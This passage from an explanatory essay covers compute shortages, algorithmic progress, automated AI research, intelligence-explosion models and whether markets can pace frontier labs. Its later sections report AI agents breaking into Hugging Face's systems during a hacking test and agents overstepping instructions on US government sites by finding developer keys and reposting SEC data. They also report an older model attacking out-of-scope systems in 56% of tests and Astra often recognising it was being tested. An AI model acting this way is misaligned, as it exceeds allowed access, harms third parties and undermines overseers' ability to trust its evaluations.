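| 1.3-fold | 36 months | 12 months |

If compute growth slowed to the world's current pace, the dispute would make a difference of only about two months. The dispute would matter far more if spending on chips stopped rising, because compute growth would then fall toward 1.3-fold a year.

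*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that methods depend on compute. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so a set that should have raised efficiency 21.7-fold raised it only 7.9-fold.

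Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which can process a whole passage in parallel and is the basis of nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributed another 3.7-fold gain in efficiency, also mainly at large scale.

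Together with smaller improvements, these changes explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. The two that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in doublings because the gains multiply. This means much of what researchers had measured as a steady flow of new ideas came from using ever more compute with a few old ones. Even if nobody invents anything, the efficiency of a series of growing Transformers rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, though it doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who expects the historical rate of algorithmic progress to continue while compute stands still would therefore be counting on some gains that require compute to grow.

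The weak point is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small models. Their largest had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers also did not test better data or reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

Data may explain much of the remaining progress. Labs used to train on raw web pages but now filter them heavily, add artificial text and pay experts to write examples. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that these changes contributed more than new algorithms, though it accepts that algorithms had recently begun to matter more. Epoch AI observes that models improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods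 that depend on scale. If so, a lab short of compute could keep improving its models by improving its data, though it would still need some compute to generate artificial text and test which data works.

### The cost of past inventions

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the inventors of each had used. A quarter needed almost none, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Researchers could have developed about half with only eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

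Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much it takes to get the method's full benefit. The Transformer shows how their results can be compatible. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, which together had about 1% of the speed of eight H100s, so a strict compute cap would not have stopped them. But its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to several hundred-fold at 2023 levels.

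Researchers disagree about how easy it is to recognize a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important methods may look unremarkable in small experiments, so a lab short of compute might overlook them. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests at larger scale. Those omissions are probably large, since OpenAI would have little reason to use so much of its research compute on experiments if eight chips were enough to find and confirm good ideas.

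Barnett also found that the compute behind new methods was growing 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would be a serious obstacle for a university but is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If compute grew more slowly, a frontier lab could therefore still test almost any single idea, but it would run fewer large tests. This should slow algorithmic progress somewhat, though probably by less than Whitfill and colleagues assume, since people can still improve data and invent faster ways to do calculations with little compute.

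### Whether scarcity speeds up progress

Some people expect a shortage to help. Albergotti (2026) argues in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that constraints force companies to concentrate on what matters, citing OpenAI's closure of Sora as an example. Barnett also expects researchers under a strict cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small budgets.

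Chinese labs offer the closest thing to a test, because American export restrictions have kept them short of advanced chips for years. Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The labs have responded by working hard to improve efficiency. DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for its model, although companies tend to cite their own work. Epoch AI found that, in October 2026, the best model with freely available weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks.

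That is a small gap for such a large difference in hardware, but the labs with the fewest chips are still behind. If scarcity sped up progress overall, they should be pulling ahead. They can also learn from the leaders, for example through distillation, in which a lab trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A lab that already has the best model can't benefit in the same way, because it has no better model to learn from.

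The leading labs also have strong reasons to be efficient when chips are plentiful. With OpenAI's compute budget of $50 billion, a 10% saving is worth $5 billion. If a shortage cut annual compute growth from fourfold to 2.6-fold, it would also have to make the algorithmic multiplier grow about 1.5 times as much each year to make up the difference, for example 5.7-fold instead of 3.7-fold. Nothing in the Chinese labs' record suggests an effect that large.

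Scarcity probably improves efficiency most in serving customers. When a lab has to turn customers away, running its models more cheaply raises profits immediately, and the lab can use the compute it saves for research. Anthropic's costs of serving customers rose far more slowly than its revenue in the first half of 2026, although it is hard to tell how much of that would have happened without a shortage.

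### Moving compute into training

Slower growth in total compute would not necessarily slow the largest training runs immediately. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, and it can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if these runs use a larger share of the chips.

OpenAI has already benefited from a similar shift within training. According to SemiAnalysis, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was complete. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of training, so labs could increase it much faster than their total compute. This may explain part of the recent speedup in time horizons, and that part should fade as reinforcement learning becomes a large share of the total.

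Labs can also take compute from experiments. Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 suggests that there was plenty to move. Suppose a lab starts from that division, its research compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and it insists on making its final runs five times larger every year:

| Year | Research compute | Final runs | Experiments | Growth of experiments | Growth of time horizon |
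|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 90 | | |
| 1 | 260 | 50 | 210 | 2.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 2 | 676 | 250 | 426 | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3 | 1,758 | 1,250 | 508 | 1.2-fold | 2.2-fold |

The last column applies Whitfill and colleagues' equation, with separate growth rates for training and experiments. If the lab had kept its original split of compute between the two, its time horizon would have grown 2.3-fold every year. Moving compute into final runs makes the time horizon grow faster than that for two years. In the third year it grows slightly slower, because experiments have nearly stopped growing, which slows algorithmic progress. The plan is impossible in the fourth year, since the final runs would need more compute than the lab's whole research budget.

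The timing depends on where the lab starts. A lab like MiniMax, whose final runs already used 23% of its research compute, would exhaust its research budget in the third year. In the equation, cutting experiments also has an immediate effect, whereas a real lab could for a while keep using ideas it had already tested.

Labs have also enlarged their training runs by making them last longer. Run times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects this growth to stop around 2027, when the longest runs reach about nine months. A lab planning a longer run would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If run times stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless labs compensated by using more chips at once.

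If growth in research compute slowed to 2.6-fold at the start of 2027, a lab that initially divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 could soften the effect on its models through 2028. The full slowdown would not reach them until 2029.

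## Whether AI that does AI research can get around the shortage

Agents already do part of the research at the leading labs. If they could do nearly all of it, a lab might keep improving its models quickly even after its supply of new chips had slowed. Many copies of its best model would work as researchers, and their discoveries would make the next model better and let it run on less compute. The same chips could then run more copies of the improved model. People who study AI call the extreme version a software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve explosively while the stock of chips stays fixed.

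The usual reply is that research also takes experiments. A lab has to test an idea on real chips before it risks a large training run on it, so a lab that added researchers without adding chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. But the extra researchers can get more out of each experiment by choosing better ideas, designing smaller tests and catching mistakes before a run starts. The dispute is therefore about how far labor can substitute for compute.

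### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily compute can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the same research for the least money will use σ% more compute per researcher. If the relative cost of researchers doubles, a lab with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while a lab with σ = 0.5 will use about 1.4 times as much.

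A production function shows how much output a set of inputs yields. If σ is constant and compute and labor have equal weight, it takes this form:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

In this example, compute, labor and output all start at 1, and labor then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8. More labor shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, and adding more labor can raise it without limit.

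| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

When σ is below 1, compute and labor are complements, and a fixed stock of chips eventually stops progress from speeding up. But at σ = 0.8, AI labor could still make research many times faster before compute became the limit.

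### What the labs' past choices suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how four labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) combined compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used far more compute per researcher. This gives an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

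Whitfill and Wu then measured compute instead by the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

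It is hard to choose between these results. The data for the first are somewhat better, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, either estimate could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

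Whether AI researchers can get around the shortage depends heavily on how small a useful experiment can be. If results from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over to full scale, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-scale test would need. Whitfill and Wu's conclusions don't change if this ratio is fixed. But if AI researchers got steadily better at learning from small experiments, the number of useful experiments they could run on the same chips would keep growing. Barnett found that inventors could have developed about half of a list of past innovations on eight H100s, which makes such improvement more plausible. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the most valuable methods show their benefits mainly at scale counts against it.

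Substitution alone would not cause an explosion, because new ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu's model has the same form as the time-horizon model, in which λ measures how much additional research effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. They suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and ask when algorithms would improve explosively on fixed hardware:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
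|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is negative, so each discovery makes the next one easier |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labor's weight is greater than β |
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for complements implausible because, if it held, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without any AI. For substitutes, λ/β must exceed 1, and the estimate that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite for OpenAI is slightly below that, at 0.95. If that figure is roughly right, AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would speed up progress for a time, but each round of improvement would be slightly weaker than the last.

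### AI researchers also need chips

The worked example assumes that the additional labor uses no compute, but AI agents run on the same scarce machines as the experiments. Suppose a lab moves 30% of its experiment compute to agents and gets ten times the labor. With σ = 2, research output still rises 4.0-fold, nearly as much as in the worked example. With σ = 0.5, it rises only 1.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold. If the lab moved half of its experiment compute with σ = 0.5, output could not rise above its starting level, however many agents it ran.

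OpenAI has already shifted a lot of compute to AI agents. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%, and such an increase can't happen twice. From now on, most growth in AI labor must come from new chips or from models that do more work per chip. Newer chips help because the world's capacity to run agents has been growing faster than its peak computing power.

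### When progress would feed itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids estimating σ and asks instead whether progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and data all stayed fixed. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an explosion. The 2026 model shows why it might not. Even fully automated research can fizzle out if discoveries get harder quickly enough. For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

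return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Historical data suggest a return of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The model measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, the last quantity is about 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that an AI that scores one point higher has to make the whole research effort about 15% more productive.

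The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, and their estimate is probably too high. But the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold could be close.

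The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the observed 9% is enough. But tenfold progress, combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, would imply that the index rises by about 25 points a year. Epoch AI has measured about 14 since late 2024. The threefold assumption implies about 18, which is closer to the measured rate.

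The acceleration could also stop partway. For example, if training a model required two processes that each used half of the compute, and AI could improve only one of them, it could at most halve the compute needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar idea to research tasks. If progress makes AI researchers cheaper but leaves some tasks to humans, those tasks limit the pace of research, so an intelligence explosion also requires AI to become able to do more of them. The paper's model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion even harder.

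A shortage might change what researchers look for. Past algorithms may have worked best at large scale because labs expected to have more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed stock of chips, human and AI researchers would concentrate on methods that work well at that scale, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how far research automation has come. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success varies widely by type of work:

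| Type of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These figures come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff may hand over different tasks as the agents improve, so the figures don't measure performance on a fixed test.

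Use has grown much faster than success. The median researcher used about $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, which is about $600,000 over a working year. The top tenth of researchers by use each used at least $23,000 a day in October. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5.

More agent time doesn't necessarily mean more research. Pre-training specialists told OpenAI that they had developed some ideas with its coding agent, but staff in post-training and safety credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more compute, so the record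 doesn't show what the agents contributed.

Similar doubts apply to Anthropic, whose engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't necessarily mean they did eight times as much research, since other work can be the bottleneck. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew far more slowly than one would forecast from METR's time horizons.

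OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents, and their answers offer a rough check on σ. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If 60% of a team with agents matches the whole team without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. Given that gain, the equal-weight production function implies that staff would give up half of their compute if σ were 2, 40% if it were 1 and 29% if it were 0.5. The median compute answer of 30% fits σ = 0.5, but it also fits σ = 1 with more weight on compute. The survey can't distinguish between the two, but compute is hard to replace in either case.

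### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models have improved at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers.

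Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. This included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI contributed to the speedup. He also said that revealing what drove it might help others go faster, according to the same article. METR warns that the index favors tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

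Anthropic's employees reported a larger effect in informal polls. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If their productivity really doubled, that would satisfy the 15% condition as long as the model gained fewer than five points on the index over the same period. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and making employees more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

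OpenAI's data suggest a smaller acceleration. Its version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14. Its measure of how well models predict text improved much faster in 2026, but the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

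Neither lab has tested what AI research agents can do with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's spending on research compute was also growing rapidly, so its agents and its experiments both had much more compute. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the review and has little confidence in this conclusion.

If the speedup survived slower compute growth, it could make up for a moderate shortage. Suppose AI makes progress 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the time-horizon model, a drop in compute growth from fourfold to 2.6-fold a year slows progress by about 31%, but with AI's help progress would still be about 24% faster than before. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, progress would fall to about a third of its old pace even with AI's help. The break-even point, where AI's help just offsets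 the slowdown, is compute growth of about 2.2-fold a year. This calculation is optimistic for the labs because it holds the speedup fixed. If compute and labor are complements, AI's help would weaken as experiments became scarcer.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters thought a large speedup this soon was unlikely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Anthropic's estimated doubling came within 15 months of those forecasts, though it is based on a different measure.

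Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the industry's leaders (not the chip analyst Dylan Patel), thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he announced that he had changed his mind. He now thinks AI is a couple of years, and "possibly only a couple of months", from matching the best human AI researchers, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

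A major reason was mathematics. OpenAI's models had worked on open problems for over a year before they began to answer long-standing questions one after another, following a single upgrade. Patel called his November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, draws the same parallel and notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that Patel had already said in an October interview that AI systems would vastly outnumber people and think much faster within a couple of years, and that he had mentioned an Anthropic employee's prediction that AI will beat humans at AI research within nine months.

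The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to testing ideas, which is where compute matters most. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, but a lab has to train a model to test a new training method. AI could therefore produce many promising ideas about AI and still have to wait for chips to find out which ones work.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A 2024 survey by Erdil and two co-authors found only mixed evidence that the returns to research are high enough for an explosion, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Erdil among those who think a lack of good data could hold AI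 back.

The two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because full automation requires more than matching the best AI researchers. AI might take over algorithm design, where results are fairly easy to check, years before it could do every other job. But if Patel is right, AI will match the best researchers at about the time the labs' compute can no longer grow faster than the world's chip supply, and the pace of progress will then depend heavily on σ. If Erdil's median is right, people will still be doing essential parts of the work at the end of 2029, and slower growth in compute will be harder to offset.

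## Whether market pressure can replace a decision about speed

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and asked for government help to arrange it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied that Amodei didn't need the help. Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic think their unreleased models are too dangerous, they should "go ahead" and slow down, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). His reply contains much of the case for leaving the speed of AI development to the market.

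### The case for the market

The most general argument is that no authority knows enough to set the right speed. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people. For example, when rents for the H200 rose much faster than rents for the H100, chipmakers could see that buyers were short of memory without asking them why. A government that set the speed of AI development would have to judge how useful and how dangerous the next models will be, and how soon. Forecasters have failed at easier questions. CSET, for instance, expected the growth of training compute to stall in 2022, just before it took off again.

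Companies also lose money when they make mistakes. Anthropic feared bankruptcy, so it ordered less compute than it could have used in early 2026, without a regulator having to tell it to be careful.

Sacks adds that customers want reliable products. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test of their hacking skills. An agent that does this is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and Sacks thinks it is now "simply good business" for the labs to give up some power for predictability. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, made a similar point in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He said alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, may become a "gating factor for scaling", and that Meta is devoting a growing share of its effort to it.

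Lawsuits could strengthen these incentives. Sacks argues that the labs face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and he prefers this threat to a system in which officials approve new models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe has already chosen liability, and its strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody can show that the producer was careless.

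Sacks also says that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly, so the frontier would slow if both companies decided to slow down. He is probably right that few companies matter. Second Thoughts counted only five that had been able to spend the billions a frontier model costs, and judged in May that three of them were getting little for their money.

However, the duopoly argument weakens the rest of the case. Dissatisfied customers have few places to go if OpenAI and Anthropic have few competitors, but a lab that slows down will lose business if it has many. Townhall, which endorsed Sacks's reply, also called AI one of the most competitive industries in America.

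### Whether customers still want the best model

Labs would have less reason to race if customers stopped caring which model was best. In August 2026 Siegler saw some signs of this. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said publicly that they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Both companies want to send each request to a suitable model, which may be a cheaper one of their own, partly because customers are complaining about cost.

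But Microsoft and Amazon are large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit from the race without leading it. They say they are still trying to build frontier models, though Siegler doubts they are trying very hard.

Sales in 2026 suggest that quality still matters a lot to customers. OpenAI's revenue stalled after a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, and Anthropic's growth had slowed a few months earlier when customers disliked its models. Because customers switch so readily, each lab has a reason to release a better model soon. Labs also want the best model for themselves, because their agents help build the next one, so they would have a reason to race even if most customers settled for something cheaper.

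### Why companies race when they would rather not

A lab receives most of the profit from moving fast, but a serious accident would mostly harm other people. Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for profits of 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each company 100 and everyone else 800. The table shows what each can expect after subtracting the risk:

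| | B paces itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces itself** | A: 50, B: 50, everyone else: 0 | A: 10, B: 70, everyone else: −80 |
| **A races** | A: 70, B: 10, everyone else: −80 | A: 30, B: 30, everyone else: −160 |

Whatever B does, A is better off racing, because it gains 30 in profits and adds only 10 to its own expected losses. B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and end up with 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if neither had raced.

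A company in this position slows down on its own only when its expected loss from racing exceeds 30, which would happen if each racer added more than 30 percentage points to the chance of disaster. By then the company would also be imposing an expected loss of more than 240 on everyone else, so it is not very reassuring that a frightened company will eventually stop.

Liability could make a company stop racing sooner. If it had to compensate other people for more than a quarter of the harm it caused them, pacing would become the better choice in the example. This is the most convincing version of Sacks's argument, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Victims may also struggle to trace an attack to a particular model, and they can sue only after they have been harmed.

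The example leaves out what customers gain from faster progress. If each racing company gave customers benefits worth more than 100, racing would be better for society as a whole, and a rule against it would be a mistake.

The labs' statements suggest a more hopeful situation, in which each would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same. Suppose racing adds 30 to a company's expected losses, overtaking a slower rival gains it 20, and falling behind a faster one loses it 40. If company A expects company B to slow down, A should slow down too, because racing would gain it 20 but lose it 30. If A expects B to race, A should race too, because it would lose 40 by falling behind and only 30 by racing.

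The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, modelled such races. The result depends on how far apart the two competitors are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure the competitors are that there is anything to win. In some cases both pause, and in others both race. There are also cases where each would like to pause but fears that the other won't, and cases where the leader pauses while the follower tries to catch up.

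The remedy depends on which case applies to the labs. In the table, A races even if it knows that B is pacing itself, so only a change in the payoffs would help. If the labs race only because they distrust each other, reliable information about what the other is doing might be enough.

Automated research could increase the disadvantage of slowing down first. Rodriguez (2026) explains in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all of the research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time and keep getting faster.

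Borrowed money adds to the pressure. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) raises the concern that the two leading companies have debts to pay and valuations to justify. Anthropic, for example, would still have to pay for most of its cloud contracts if it slowed down and its customers left.

### What the labs promised about rivals

OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its Preparedness Framework, which defines which model abilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective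 level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Rodriguez considers it proof that the labs have written competitive pressure into their own rules. The clause's conditions are stricter than this reading suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He reasoned that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others keep moving fast. So both companies that Sacks told to slow down on their own had already said that their caution depends on their rivals.

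### The Astra pause

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it barred frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Four days later,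 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it would release the model soon.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring system alone adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors.

According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. The pause supports Sacks on one point, that a leading lab can stop without a law, an antitrust waiver or a promise from its rivals. Altman said the whole industry should agree on shared safety standards, but OpenAI acted alone, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) noted.

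The Astra pause looks more like a deliberate decision than a response to market pressure. A threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance required it to slow Astra, and the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Market pressure is still hard to rule out, because the attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI in front of its customers, and Sacks would point to the danger of lawsuits.

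The company also controlled every part of it. It chose which training to stop, continued smaller runs, and decided what evidence would be enough to restart. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. By August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

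The evidence for restarting was also weaker than it first appeared. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and left other systems within reach to see whether the models would attack those instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behavior may not carry over to real use. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. This is a problem for Sacks's argument too, because customers can punish a lab for failures they see, but they can't choose the safer model if even expert testers can't tell whether a model is safe.

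OpenAI paused training again on September 25, less than a month after restarting its largest run. It had found that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys for the Department of Education's data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

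Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply, and they want shared rules so that labs don't suffer for being careful. The company has an interest in saying so, but its account fits the example in which two companies would both slow down if they could trust each other.

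### Whether the labs want to save money

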